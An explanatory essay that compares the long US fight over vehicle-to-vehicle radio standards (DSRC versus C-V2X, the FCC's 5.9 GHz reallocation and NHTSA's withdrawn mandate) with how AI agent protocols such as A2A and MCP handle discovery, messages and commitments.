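# What the vehicle-to-vehicle communication standards fight teaches about protocols between AI agents

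## What vehicle-to-vehicle messages and AI agent protocols are

Vehicle-to-vehicle communication (V2V) is the exchange of short radio messages between nearby cars without a cell tower. Its main use is to warn drivers of a collision before they or their car's cameras and radar can detect the danger. The broader term V2X also covers messages to and from roadside equipment, pedestrians and networks. Engineers and governments have worked on V2V for more than 25 years, yet most cars still lack it. The US road-safety regulator proposed in 2017 to require it in all new light vehicles, but withdrew the proposal six years later (Federal Register, 2023).

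An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to take actions toward a goal on behalf of a person or organization. An agent protocol is a published set of rules for how agents find, identify and message tools or one another. Agent protocols are much newer than vehicle-to-vehicle standards, and the best-known ones appeared between late 2024 and the spring of 2025. Their designers have to make competing companies' products work together on first contact, even when the products' owners have never dealt with each other. Car engineers faced this problem first, but whether their experience is a useful guide depends on how similar the two kinds of system are.

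### A braking car beyond a blind curve

A driver rounds a blind curve on a two-lane road and brakes hard for a fallen branch. Another car is following 150 metres behind at 80 kilometres an hour, just under seven seconds away. Trees block the view between them, so the second driver can't see the brake lights, and the second car's camera and radar, which need a line of sight, can't detect the first car.

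Both cars carry a V2V radio unit. In the front car, sensors supply the speed and brake status, and a satellite receiver supplies the position. The unit packs these readings into a Basic Safety Message, the short, repeated broadcast at the core of V2V. *V2X Communications Message Set Dictionary* (2024), a standard from the vehicle engineering society SAE International, defines the format. Every message starts with core data, mainly position, speed, heading and brake status. An optional block can follow, with extras such as a predicted path or a flag for hard braking.

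The unit adds a digital signature so that receivers can check that the message comes from an authorized device, then broadcasts the signed message to any receiver in range. It repeats this about ten times a second, or less often when many cars are using the channel. At 80 kilometres an hour, a car moves a little over two metres between messages. SAE International says the range is generally less than 1,000 metres. In its 2017 proposal, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; V2V Communications*, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) expected a range of 300 metres or more, nearly double that of some sensor systems of the time.

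Radio signals can travel around corners and past obstructions, so the second car receives the message while the trees still hide the first. Its unit checks the signature, compares the reported position and heading with its own, and works out that a car ahead in its path is slowing sharply. A light or a sound then warns the driver, who brakes before the curve. Engineers call this function the Emergency Electronic Brake Light. In Iteris' *Physical Object*, a page of the US reference architecture for connected transport, one car recognizes its own emergency braking and broadcasts a notification, and the other warns its driver. Iteris' *VS02* lists several other warnings that the same stream of messages supports, covering forward collisions, cars in the blind spot, crossing traffic at intersections, left turns and loss of control.

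The message contains no instructions for the second car. NHTSA proposed to fix the message's content by law and leave the warnings to manufacturers, expecting that a common supply of data would bring competing applications. The front car broadcasts whether or not anything receives the message, and it gets no reply and no information about whether the warning helped. The SAE dictionary does include a way for one car to request that another add particular items to its broadcasts, but the receiving car may ignore a request it does not support.

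### Two radios and the bodies behind them

Two incompatible radio technologies can carry the Basic Safety Message. The older one, dedicated short-range communications (DSRC), derives from Wi-Fi through the IEEE 802.11p standard. It links cars to one another and to roadside units without a cellular network. Its European variant is called ITS-G5.

C-V2X, or cellular vehicle-to-everything, is based on mobile-phone standards. Telecommunications and car companies developed it in 2017, according to the US Congressional Research Service briefing *Smart Cars and Trucks* (2021). Two cars with C-V2X exchange messages directly, without a cell tower to schedule or relay them, though the equipment can also connect to a cellular network. DSRC and C-V2X radios cannot receive each other's transmissions, even when the messages are identical.

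Many bodies affect whether the warning reaches the second driver, and none controls the whole process. Carmakers decide whether to install a unit, unless a road-safety regulator such as NHTSA requires one. Radio regulators, such as the Federal Communications Commission in the United States, decide which frequencies the units may use and can also dictate the technology. Standards organizations write the technical rules. SAE International defines the messages, the engineering association IEEE defines the DSRC radio and the security format, and the 3rd Generation Partnership Project, a telecommunications group, defines the C-V2X radio.

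### One task between two agents

The nearest equivalent among AI agents is a job that one company's agent hands to another's. Ghumare's guide for software developers, *A2A v1.0* (2026), describes a planning agent that needs a driving route and requests it from a vendor's agent it has never interacted with. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, lets one agent discover another and hand it tasks. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic launched in November 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. The Agentic AI Foundation has hosted both protocols since August 2026, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026).

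The first step is discovery. The vendor publishes an Agent Card, a structured text file at a fixed path on its web domain, where any A2A software will look for it. The card gives the agent's name and skills, the addresses at which it accepts requests, and how to authenticate. The addresses are listed in the vendor's order of preference, each with a protocol version, and the planning agent uses the first one it supports. If it supports none, the exchange fails at this step.

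The planning agent then sends a message. In Ghumare's sample code, its text is "Route Mountain View to SFO, avoid tolls" (SFO is San Francisco's airport). A message can also contain files, links or structured data. The vendor's agent may reply immediately. For longer work, it opens a task, which is a record with its own ID number, and returns that number to the client.

From then on the planning agent follows the task through a fixed set of states. *Submitted* and *working* mean the task is under way. It pauses at *input required* or *authorization required* when the vendor's agent needs something from the planning agent, such as a departure time. It ends as *completed*, *failed*, *canceled* or *rejected*. The planning agent can check the state at intervals, hold a connection open for updates, or give the vendor an address to notify.

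Meanwhile the vendor's agent needs a map, which it requests through MCP. The MCP client, a component of the agent's software, connects to an MCP server, a program that offers tools such as a database search. The client sends a short request with the tool's name and arguments, and the server returns the output. The release post of the Model Context Protocol (2026) gives the example of calling a tool named "search" with the query "otters". The planning agent sees none of this, because A2A treats the agent at the other end as opaque. An A2A client gets the card, the task number and the states, but not the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan.

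When the route is ready, the vendor's agent returns it as an artifact, A2A's term for the product of a task, and sets the task's state to *completed*. Sending another message to that task produces an error, so any new request has to start a new task.

These details come from recent versions. A2A reached version 1.0, its first stable specification, on March 12, 2026. The MCP version of July 28, 2026 dropped the opening handshake between client and server. Every request now carries its own protocol version and a description of the sender, which makes it more like a Basic Safety Message, which is complete in itself.

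*A Survey of Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Ehtesham, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes two other protocols that recur in the literature. The Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), from IBM, lets agents exchange general-purpose messages through ordinary web requests. It merged into A2A in August 2025, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) uses decentralized identifiers so that agents can find and authenticate one another across the open internet without a central intermediary.

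The distinction between MCP and A2A is less clear in practice than in the specifications. Predoaia, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination*, built the same team of agents once on each protocol and gave it a software-design task. MCP was enough to coordinate the agents and took less work overall, but the researchers had to write their own code to keep track of conversations and tasks. A2A supplied those functions but made the program much more complicated. The researchers tried only one pattern of cooperation, so their result does not show which protocol suits larger systems.

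A Basic Safety Message and an A2A request also differ in how much of their meaning the standard fixes. Speed and heading are physical quantities, and the SAE dictionary defines each data element, so two carmakers have little room to interpret the same number differently. By contrast, a request to "avoid tolls" might rule out toll roads altogether, or only where a free road is nearly as fast. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu et al., 2026) examined 18 agent protocols and found that most deliver and format messages well but offer little help in checking that both sides understand them the same way. Developers make up for this with instructions to the model and custom code. An agent can use A2A's *input required* state to ask what its client meant, but the protocol does not require it to.

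### Status, intent and commitment

A message can describe the present, announce a plan or make a promise, and both cars and agents need these kept apart.

Status reporting means stating how things stand now. The braking car reports its status when it broadcasts its speed and brake status, and the vendor's agent does so when it marks a task as *working*. The receiver only has to worry about whether the report is accurate and up to date.

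With intent signalling, the sender tells others what it plans to do without being bound to do it. A car might announce that it will move into the left lane in three seconds, then stay put because a motorcycle appears. A vendor's agent might write that it will check live traffic before it sends the route, then skip the check because the traffic service is slow. Neither has broken a rule, and each announcement was still useful if the receiver allowed for a change of plan.

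A commitment is a promise backed by something that prevents, penalizes or reveals a breach, so the other party doesn't have to rely on the sender's good will alone. For example, a car on a highway might agree to hold a gap open for a merging car, and both might keep the signed messages. If the gap closes, the messages show who broke the agreement. Or the vendor's agent might promise a route within one minute, with its owner forfeiting a deposit if the route comes late.

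The Basic Safety Message consists almost entirely of information about the car's status. Even its predicted path is projected from the car's present speed and turning, so it doesn't account for a driver's intention to swerve. SAE International has a separate message for sharing and coordinating maneuvers, with its own rules in another standard.

A2A's task states are also status reports. The *submitted* state does not commit the vendor to finishing the task, and *completed* means only that the vendor's agent has reported the work done. Ghumare calls one field of the Agent Card "a promise, not a wish list", because an agent that lists no support for notifications must answer a request for them with an error. But that promise concerns the interface and does not assure the client of a good route.

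The word "detectable" in the definition matters most when the agents belong to different companies. Early languages for software agents defined a message by the beliefs and intentions behind it, which one company cannot inspect in another's agent. Predoaia and colleagues describe the later preference for definitions based on publicly observable facts, such as which commitments an agent has made and which it has fulfilled.

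### The two systems layer by layer

The parts of the two systems line up as follows.

| Layer | Between cars | Between AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | Direct radio over a few hundred metres, by DSRC or C-V2X | Mostly ordinary internet connections, at any distance |
| Message | Basic Safety Message with fixed fields | MCP tool call; A2A message, task and artifact, often in free text |
| Identity | Signature and certificate on broadcasts, designed not to reveal which car is sending | Agent Card, which the publisher can sign, plus login credentials |
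| Behavior | The receiving car's software decides whether to warn; the driver decides whether to brake | Each owner's agent decides whether to accept a task and how to use the result |

The two are most alike in the message and identity rows, where both groups of engineers have to make a stranger's data readable and traceable to its sender. They are least alike in the channel row, because cars need scarce radio spectrum that a government allocates, while agents use the existing internet.

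Apart from the layers, the most obvious difference is physical danger. A late or false warning on the road can lead to an injury within seconds, while a bad answer from a route-planning agent usually wastes time or money. An agent that controls machinery or medical equipment, however, could also injure people.

Hardware life is another difference. NHTSA warned that any new technology takes many years to spread through the fleet because cars last a long time and owners replace them slowly. A wrong choice of radio therefore stays on the road for just as long. Agent protocols are software, and their maintainers work on much shorter timescales. In the Model Context Protocol, at least twelve months must now pass between the decision to retire a feature and its removal. An A2A agent can also offer an old and a new version side by side on the same machine, which gives its owner time to change over.

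Vehicles and AI agents also differ in how closely the parties' interests align. Two drivers on a collision course both want to avoid the crash, so an honest report of position and speed nearly always serves both. The owners of two agents may want opposite things, as a buyer and a seller do when they negotiate a price. Either might profit if their agent overstated what it could deliver or dropped a deal when a better one appeared. Cars could therefore do a lot with status reports alone, but agents that trade with one another will need commitments much sooner.

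## The American fight over the radio band and the mandate, 1999 to 2026

Two American agencies with different duties shaped V2V. NHTSA belongs to the Department of Transportation, which is responsible for road safety. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which is independent of the department, manages the radio spectrum outside federal government use. It must put that spectrum to its best use for the whole public, not only drivers.

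### A reserved band and a proposed rule

In 1998 Congress told the department to develop a national "intelligent transportation system" and told the FCC to consider, in consultation with the department, how much spectrum the system would need. In October 1999 the FCC reserved 75 megahertz, from 5.850 to 5.925 gigahertz, which engineers call the 5.9 GHz band. It assigned only 20 of the 75 megahertz to crash avoidance between vehicles and to public-safety uses such as preventing collisions at intersections, and the rest to other transport services. The FCC's rules also required licensees to use DSRC.

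The technology then matured slowly. In comments that Cooper (2020), of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, passed on to the FCC, the department dated the growth of the V2X industry from 2014, when researchers completed critical safety tests. That was 15 years after the FCC set aside the band.

On January 12, 2017, NHTSA published its proposal to require V2V in all new light vehicles. It used DSRC as the basis for every technical requirement and for its expectations of how many crashes the system would prevent. A carmaker could use a different radio only if that radio could exchange messages with DSRC units. C-V2X, which appeared that same year, could not do this on its own.

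NHTSA received 492 comments on its proposal to require V2V in every new car. Most of the companies and associations supported a mandate, while most of the individual citizens worried about cybersecurity, privacy or sensitivity to electromagnetic fields. The mandate also depended on the FCC, which was already considering whether to open the 5.9 GHz band to unlicensed devices such as Wi-Fi routers. NHTSA asked what this would mean for V2V, and about 20 automotive organizations replied. According to the Federal Register notice that later withdrew the proposal, they generally thought NHTSA would have to revisit the mandate if the rules for the band changed.

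### The FCC's case for taking back 45 megahertz

Almost three years later, NHTSA had still not issued a final rule. In December 2019 the FCC proposed to open the lower 45 megahertz of the band to unlicensed devices and keep the upper 30 for vehicles. The proposal, published as *Use of the 5.850-5.925 GHz Band* (2020), would have given C-V2X exclusive use of 20 of those 30 megahertz and opened the other 10 to C-V2X, DSRC or both.

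The final order went further and made C-V2X the only technology permitted in the whole 30 megahertz after a transition period. Three commissioners approved the order on November 18, 2020, and two concurred (FCC, 2020).

The FCC argued mainly that the reservation had failed. Its order (Federal Register, 2021) described DSRC as present in some traffic projects but not widely deployed in consumer cars. The FCC found that no car on the market in 2020 used the band for a safety feature. It added that supporters of V2V had promised for years that deployment was close, "with no discernable change in the marketplace."

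The FCC also argued that other equipment already did much of what V2V was meant to do. Radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, warned drivers of obstacles and unsafe lane changes and could brake the car in an emergency. None of these needed the 5.9 GHz band. The FCC accepted that V2V still had a role, but considered 30 megahertz enough for the core safety messages, and noted that it had assigned only 20 megahertz for them in 1999.

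The third argument was the value of Wi-Fi, which the commission tried to put in dollars. The 45 megahertz lay next to an existing Wi-Fi band, and together they made room for more wide channels. Wi-Fi users had two 80-megahertz channels in common use, for example, and would gain a third. The FCC assumed that consumers would fill it, so traffic at that width would rise by half. It weighted the gain at each channel width by that width's share of traffic and arrived at 8.4% more Wi-Fi traffic overall. It multiplied this by a forecast of national Wi-Fi traffic, then by the average price internet providers charge per gigabyte. At a discount rate of 7%, the result was $17.2 billion for 2023 to 2025.

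The commission called this estimate conservative because it left out benefits to consumers beyond what they paid. The figure doubled to $34.8 billion with a different source for the providers' revenue. Both calculations assume that Wi-Fi was short of capacity, although the FCC had opened another 1,200 megahertz to unlicensed devices months before, in April 2020.

The FCC weighed only one cost against the benefits, the one-time expense of moving existing licensees into the upper 30 megahertz. V2V supporters put that expense above $500 million. The commission thought that was probably too high, and even the full amount would have been small next to the benefits.

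### The replies on lives, spectrum and interference

The U.S. Department of Transportation (2020) objected that this calculation left out the main harm, telling the FCC in a letter twelve days before the vote that its analysis "still does not address the loss of safety benefits." More than 36,000 people had died on American roads in 2018, and over six million crashes had been reported to the police that year. The department's internal *Preliminary Technical Assessment*, which carried a disclaimer that it was not official policy, estimated that the change would delay any reduction in accidents by another five years while engineers developed and standardized new equipment.

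The FCC expected no loss of life, and so counted none, because it thought 30 megahertz would carry the same safety messages as before. Whether its calculation was sound therefore depends on how much spectrum those messages need and whether Wi-Fi in the adjacent band would interfere with them.

The department argued that the record was "far too thin" to show that 30 megahertz of spectrum would be enough. Basic Safety Messages might fit, but engineers were also developing messages that would let cars share sensor data or coordinate maneuvers, and these needed more room. In reply, the FCC could cite a 2017 proposal from the department's own NHTSA, which indicated that applications able to prevent a large proportion of crashes might need only 10 megahertz. The department answered that the proposal covered only messages between vehicles, not everything the band was for.

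Interference was the more urgent complaint. Every transmitter leaks some power outside its channel, and under the new plan the Wi-Fi channels would end exactly where the vehicle channels began. Laboratory tests by the department and further tests by a consortium of carmakers found that unlicensed devices at the proposed power levels would cause significant interference. The department wrote that this might leave vehicles with much less than 30 megahertz, "or perhaps none at all."

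The FCC responded by keeping the new Wi-Fi devices indoors. Routers for the band could not be weatherproof, run on batteries or accept an external antenna, and had to carry a label restricting them to indoor use. The commission let these indoor routers leak 20 decibels more, or a hundred times the power, into the vehicle channels than it allowed in the neighboring Wi-Fi band. It expected walls and distance to weaken the signal. The trade association for connected transport argued that the limits would still fail to protect the vehicles (ITS America, 2021). But the department had been particularly concerned about outdoor devices, and the order gave it much of what it needed there by postponing general outdoor use. The FCC had still not ruled on that use in November 2024.

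State road agencies objected because they had already spent public money. Transportation authorities in all 50 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico signed a letter asking the FCC to preserve the whole band. Colorado's transportation department had installed almost 200 V2X devices and expected to triple that number, and it told the FCC that the uncertainty was "concerning". In December 2019 the FCC had also frozen applications for new or expanded installations, to prevent a rush of requests while it considered the change. The department complained that the freeze blocked roadside projects that were ready to build and complied with every rule then in force.

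The carmakers' association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, offered at least five million radios in vehicles and beside roads within five years if the FCC preserved all 75 megahertz.

The tone grew sharper as the vote approached. Claims Journal (2020) reported that the Treasury warned that a smaller band would hand America's lead in connected vehicles to China. An FCC spokesman replied that more support for DSRC would be like "doubling down on zeppelins" to lead the world in air travel.

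### What the court decided

ITS America and the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials challenged the order in the federal appeals court in Washington. They asked the judges to cancel the transfer of the 45 megahertz but leave the switch to C-V2X in place. A network of amateur radio operators, who also used the band, wanted the court to strike down the whole order.

The court rejected all the challenges on August 12, 2022. Judge Walker (2022), in *Intelligent Transportation Society of America v. Federal Communications Commission*, first addressed the 1998 law, in which Congress had required the FCC to consider the needs of connected vehicles and consult the Transportation Department. The FCC had done both, and Congress had not given the department a veto. The judge reasoned that a veto would let the department enter any spectrum proceeding and demand the frequencies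 for transport.

He then held that the FCC had adequately explained why 30 megahertz was enough. The carmakers' offer of five million radios did not change this, because the FCC believed that even a fully developed system would not need the entire band. He also held that the commission had not unlawfully revoked anyone's license, because licensees could still provide essentially the same services in the upper 30 megahertz, and the law allows the FCC to make them use new equipment.

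These rulings concern the FCC's powers and the quality of its explanation. American courts uphold an agency's decision if it falls within a "zone of reasonableness", and they give the FCC particular latitude in technical predictions about spectrum. Walker wrote that the challengers had offered no reason to think the FCC was arbitrary in finding that its restrictions dealt with interference. He did not have to decide whether routers would disturb safety messages, or whether the country would have been safer with the old plan. The court also did not closely examine the choice of C-V2X over DSRC, because the transport groups had not contested it.

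The Transportation Department's objections carried little weight by then. The Justice Department had joined the FCC's defense on behalf of the executive branch, which includes the Transportation Department, and the court treated the earlier concerns as ones the government no longer held.

The two transport groups called the ruling "a blow to transportation safety for all Americans" in a statement carried by the AASHTO Journal's *Court Dismisses Lawsuit Over 5.9 GHz Spectrum Reallocation*. The consumer group Public Knowledge welcomed the ruling as the end of a subsidy for the car industry's "speculation" on services still in development after more than 20 years.

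### A chosen radio without rules

The court case settled who could decide, but the technical rules in force were still those for DSRC, even though the 2020 order had chosen C-V2X as the only radio technology for the future. Carmakers could lawfully install DSRC, which the FCC planned to abolish, but needed special permission to install C-V2X.

A group of carmakers, state transportation departments and equipment manufacturers jointly applied for that permission, and the FCC (2022) invited public comment in June 2022. It granted the waiver on April 24, 2023, 29 months after the order. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Approves C-V2X Technology for Connected Vehicles Ahead of Final ITS Rules* (2023) quotes the commission's reasoning that a refusal would "further entrench" DSRC. This time the Transportation Department supplied technical analysis to help the FCC decide.

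More waivers followed. One letter from the FCC (2023) covered state and local road agencies, equipment makers and a company that develops automated vehicles. All the recipients had to agree to use only 20 of the 30 megahertz for the time being and to make their equipment comply with whatever final rules the commission later adopted.

NHTSA withdrew its proposal on November 20, 2023, nearly seven years after publishing it. The agency still believed V2V held "tremendous promise". But a new radio had appeared and the FCC had rewritten the rules for the band, so NHTSA concluded it could not reasonably revise the proposal. The agency would need significant further analysis to decide whether a V2V standard was appropriate and what it should require.

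If NHTSA had finalized its 2017 proposal, it would have required cars to carry a radio that the FCC was about to shut down, or one that could exchange messages with it. The proposal's forecasts of prevented crashes were also based on DSRC. To start again with C-V2X, NHTSA would have needed data on its performance, but the Department of Transportation had told the FCC in 2020 that neither the department nor the FCC had tested it in demanding traffic.

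### How each agency made the other's decision harder

Each agency acted sensibly given its duty, but each one's caution gave the other a reason to hold back. The FCC judged the band by its use, and the band looked idle because few carmakers had installed radios without a mandate. NHTSA had to justify a mandate by the crashes it would prevent over decades. It couldn't forecast that reliably while the FCC might change both the frequencies and the type of radio that cars would use.

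The carmakers faced the same circular problem. They promised radios if the FCC preserved the band, but the FCC wanted to see radios before it would preserve so much of it, and neither could be sure the other would deliver. To break the deadlock, the department proposed a negotiated rulemaking, a formal procedure in which agencies and affected groups draft a rule together. The FCC saw further delay as the greater harm and went ahead alone. In a later letter, House Transportation Committee Democrats (2021) repeated the department's complaint that the FCC had not given enough weight to its expertise.

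The FCC was at most part of the reason the mandate ended, though. NHTSA had 35 months to finish a rule between its own proposal and the FCC's, and most of the industry supported one. The possibility of sharing the band and the arrival of C-V2X were both known in that period, and may have made the agency hesitate. The withdrawal notice does not explain why the agency made no decision in those months. Even with a secure band, carmakers would have had commercial reasons to wait, because the first cars with V2V would have had almost no others to warn.

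### The shutdown of DSRC and the bill for early adopters

The FCC adopted its final rules for C-V2X on November 20, 2024, four years after choosing the technology. *Use of the 5.850-5.925 GHz Band* (2024) lets operators use the 30 megahertz as separate 10-megahertz channels or combine them, and gives safety-of-life messages priority over all others. Carmakers and the 5G Automotive Association, an industry group that promotes C-V2X, had asked for another 40 megahertz for advanced uses. The commission refused and told them to find out through testing how much the existing spectrum could do.

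The same order set the end date for DSRC. Most commenters had accepted the two-year transition the FCC proposed, which public agencies needed for budgeting, purchasing and installation. The two years began when the rules appeared in the Federal Register on December 13, 2024. Since February 11, 2025, the FCC has issued new licenses for C-V2X only. On December 14, 2026, it will delete all remaining DSRC roadside units from its licenses, and operators must have switched off or replaced those units by then.

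There is no sign of a late extension. The law firm Wiley's *Wireless Roundup (December 2026)* (2026), dated December 1, lists no extension among its key deadlines or on the agenda for the FCC's December 17 meeting, which comes after the shutdown anyway. The commission's staff can grant waivers without a meeting, as they did in 2023, so individual operators could still get relief.

The operators who have to replace their equipment are mostly state and local road agencies, which had installed roadside units for trials and fitted DSRC to buses, trucks and other fleet vehicles. The FCC first required them to leave the lower 45 megahertz by July 2022, which in many cases they could do with a software update. The second change, to C-V2X, is more expensive because it requires new radios. Utah's transportation department told the FCC that it could not turn off its vehicle units remotely and planned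 to replace them all at night to minimize disruption.

Utah also proposed that the makers and users of the new Wi-Fi devices cover the cost, since they had gained the spectrum. There was a precedent in the 1990s, when companies that wanted frequencies for mobile phones compensated the microwave operators they displaced. The carmakers' alliance and the Institute of Transportation Engineers supported the idea. Cable companies replied that it would be unreasonable to charge schools, hospitals and households for access to a band that its licensees had hardly used in 20 years, and that there was no practical way to collect the money. Consumer groups objected to reimbursing anyone for an investment in a failed technology.

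In 2024 the FCC sided with the opponents and decided to take no action on reimbursement, a question it had left open in 2020 because it had not yet asked for comments on a compensation scheme. It reasoned, citing the Supreme Court, that a license gives its holder no lasting right to a frequency. It also said the law does not require it to pay when it modifies a license in the public interest. It added that agencies had known about the change since 2020 and could buy C-V2X equipment in their normal budget cycles with money they would otherwise have spent on DSRC. That may be true for units due for replacement anyway, but an agency with newly installed DSRC equipment has to give up years of use.

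The commission was more lenient about a missed filing deadline. Licensees had 15 days in July 2022 to certify that they had left the lower part of the band, and those who did not automatically lost their licenses. The FCC's *Wireless Telecommunications Bureau and Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Provide Guidance* (2025) reports that 82 of 124 active licensees missed the deadline. Strict enforcement would have removed most of the organizations likely to install C-V2X, so the commission's staff restored the licenses and allowed another 90 days.

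They thought it likely that many of the 82 had no registered equipment in the lower band, which supports the FCC's old complaint that the band was mostly empty. The American C-V2X effort was also small in early 2025. Only 28 licensees had received waivers to start before the final rules, and the commission had described deployment as "only just beginning" a few months earlier. The United States still has no government mandate for V2V.

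### What an unfinished rule does to investment

The 1999 reservation protected V2V for two decades. Without it, other users would probably have filled the band before the first safety tests were complete, and states would have had little reason to build anything. But the reservation was tied to one technology, so for years a different radio could lawfully use the band only in experiments or under waivers. The protection also lasted only as long as the FCC believed in the project.

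AI agents need no reserved band, so this part of the history has no counterpart among them, but the effect of unfinished rules does carry over. For nearly seven years, carmakers knew that NHTSA might require V2V, but not whether it would or with which radio. For four years after the FCC chose a radio, they did not know the technical limits their equipment would have to meet. Anyone who built early risked having to rebuild without compensation, and the road agencies that did build early are now paying to rebuild. A government could create a similar problem by announcing that agents must identify themselves in some standard way, then leaving the standard open for years. Companies would have reason to put off the work or build something provisional. The delay should cost less than it did on the road, since software is cheaper to replace than radios, unless the rule also covered long-lived equipment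 with agents built in.

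## Two incompatible radios beneath one message format

The switch from DSRC to C-V2X did not require a new Basic Safety Message. The two radios are incompatible because they turn data into a signal differently and use different rules for how cars take turns on a shared channel.

### How each radio gets a turn

No tower assigns turns in either system. If two nearby cars send at the same moment on the same frequencies, their signals overlap and a receiver may lose both messages.

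A DSRC unit listens before it sends, as a Wi-Fi router does. When a message is ready, the unit measures the energy on the channel and sends if the channel stays quiet for a short fixed interval. If another car is transmitting, the unit picks a random number of very short waiting periods, counts them down only while the channel is quiet, and then sends. Because the wait is random, two waiting cars are unlikely to start sending at the same time.

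Listening and counting down before sending causes almost no delay on a quiet road. On a crowded one, units wait longer and more of them finish their countdowns at the same moment. Listening also fails when two cars are out of each other's range but both within range of a third, because neither detects the other and their messages collide at the third car. Receivers don't acknowledge broadcasts, so the senders don't find out that their messages collided.

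C-V2X uses reservations instead. In its direct mode, the radios set their clocks by satellite and divide the channel into a grid, with time slots of one millisecond that are each split into several frequency blocks. *Analytical Models of the Performance of C-V2X Mode 4 Vehicular Communications* (2018) calls the method sensing-based semi-persistent scheduling. It works as follows:

1. The unit monitors the grid for a second to learn which positions other cars are using.
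2. It rules out positions that another car has reserved and whose signal it receives strongly.
3. It takes the quietest fifth of the grid and picks one position there at random.
4. It sends its next 5 to 15 messages in that position, at regular intervals.
5. When the count runs out, it either keeps the position or picks a new one, again by chance.

Reservations keep the delay predictable, and several cars can send in the same millisecond on different frequencies. But a radio can't receive while it transmits, so two cars that send in the same millisecond miss each other's messages. If two cars reserve the same time and frequency, their messages collide at every repetition. At ten messages a second, a run of 15 collisions lasts a second and a half, in which a car at 80 kilometres an hour travels 33 metres.

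### Why the message doesn't get across

A DSRC transmission fills its whole channel, can start at any moment, and opens with a known pattern that receivers use to detect it. A C-V2X transmission fills only some of the frequency blocks, starts at a millisecond boundary, and comes with a control signal that receivers use to locate the data. The two also use different error-correcting codes. A DSRC receiver can measure the energy of a C-V2X signal but can't recover the data, because it never finds the opening pattern.

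The car's software could read the data if they did get through. *DSRC vs. C-V2X for Safety Applications*, a page from the V2X chip maker Autotalks, describes the network, security and application layers as identical for both. The sender's unit signs the message in the IEEE 1609.2 format before passing it to the radio, so the signature does not depend on the type of radio.

For a time, American carmakers seemed likely to split between the two radios. Alleven pointed out in *Editor's Corner—DSRC vs C-V2X* that General Motors' DSRC-equipped Cadillacs could not exchange warnings with the C-V2X cars Ford was planning. If equipped cars were split evenly, half of their encounters with each other would produce no warning.

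### What the comparative tests measured

The best-known comparison came from the 5G Automotive Association (5GAA), which promotes C-V2X. Ford and Qualcomm, which makes C-V2X chips, ran the tests for 5GAA's *V2X Functional and Performance Test Report* (2019). They fitted identical Ford sedans with the two kinds of radio, parked one car and drove another back and forth along a 1.35-kilometre track. They defined range as the distance within which at least 90% of messages arrived.

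| Condition | DSRC range (metres) | C-V2X range (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 925 | More than 1,350 (end of track) |
| One obstruction between the cars | 425 | 625 / 725 |
| Intersection with two obstructions | 90 / 400 | 600 / 800 |
| Wi-Fi transmitter near the parked car | 550 | 950 |
| DSRC transmitter in the next channel | 100 / 325 | 950 |

When the table gives two distances, the shorter one is where reception first dipped below 90%. The DSRC dip at 90 metres matters because V2V is most useful at blocked intersections and blind curves.

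Without congestion, the two radios had similar delays, and both were fast enough for safety warnings. To test congestion, Ford and Qualcomm simulated 576 extra devices in a laboratory, with about twice the traffic the channel could carry. The C-V2X units kept their delays within their limit of 100 milliseconds, while the extra devices automatically sent less often. Ford and Qualcomm did not run this test on DSRC, so the report relied on other researchers for its claim that DSRC delays grow rapidly under load.

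Ford and Qualcomm also had to rerun some DSRC tests in March 2019, because a wrong setting in the first round in 2018 had stopped the DSRC unit from combining the signals of its two antennas. NXP, which makes DSRC chips, still objected to the equipment and settings. NXP's *On the 5GAA Comparison Between LTE-V2X and DSRC/IEEE 802.11p* puts DSRC about 2 decibels ahead in a fair comparison, whereas 5GAA had put it 15 decibels behind, a factor of about 30 in signal power. Qualcomm and NXP both had chips to sell, so a test by a buyer was valuable.

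Utah's transportation department commissioned Panasonic, which was building the state's connected-vehicle system, to test the reception range of both radios. *Field Tests on DSRC and C-V2X Range of Reception on Utah Roadways* (Zhong, Cordova and colleagues, 2021) describes five days of driving in October 2020 on city streets and a mountain highway. The cars made five round trips on each route with each radio, while roadside units recorded the messages they received.

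C-V2X had about 25% more range than DSRC on average, though its lead varied from 5% to 163% by location. Over 97% of the DSRC tests and over 99% of the C-V2X tests exceeded the expected 300 metres. Utah concluded that either radio was adequate for collecting data from cars. But the test did not cover messages between cars or heavy radio traffic. The security functions were also off, and C-V2X had a channel twice as wide as DSRC's.

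The main gap in the evidence was therefore performance in heavy traffic. U.S. DOT's *Test Plan and Test Procedures Summary* (2021) set out a government test with more than 250 physical devices, about as many as a 20-megahertz channel can hold in theory, and simulated traffic from up to 1,500 devices. The department also wanted to know whether C-V2X would keep working if cars lost the satellite signal that aligns their clocks. NHTSA (2024) told Congress that initial government results showed C-V2X performing about as well as DSRC under heavy congestion and interference, but that interference in extreme cases needed more study with actual warning applications.

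*A survey on road safety and traffic efficiency vehicular applications* (2024) covers simulation studies in which DSRC's radio standard delivered messages more reliably than C-V2X in medium and heavy traffic, and with less delay. The simulated messages varied in size and timing, as European safety messages do, so they often didn't fit the reserved positions. Basic Safety Messages sent steadily, ten times a second, should fit them better.

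Longer range also has a drawback in dense traffic, because each transmission interferes with more cars. *Scalable Cellular V2X Solutions* (2023) found that C-V2X needs its own congestion control, and that adjusting how often cars transmit is enough without also adjusting transmission power. Results depend heavily on such settings, which may explain some of the disagreement between the two camps.

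The evidence for C-V2X's longer range on an uncrowded channel is fairly good, since it comes from a buyer as well as a seller. Its advantage in dense traffic is unproven. All these tests counted messages, so they don't show which radio would prevent more crashes.

### New generations and double radios

Each radio has a successor, and the two successors treat older equipment differently. IEEE required 802.11bd, the successor to DSRC's 802.11p, to work with the old units, which limits how far engineers can change the design. *IEEE 802.11bd & 5G NR V2X* (2019) explains that a new unit can send messages in the old format, with extra error-correction data that old units ignore. For functions that only new cars have, a new unit can use a format that old units cannot decode but still recognize as a transmission, so the old units wait for it to end before transmitting.

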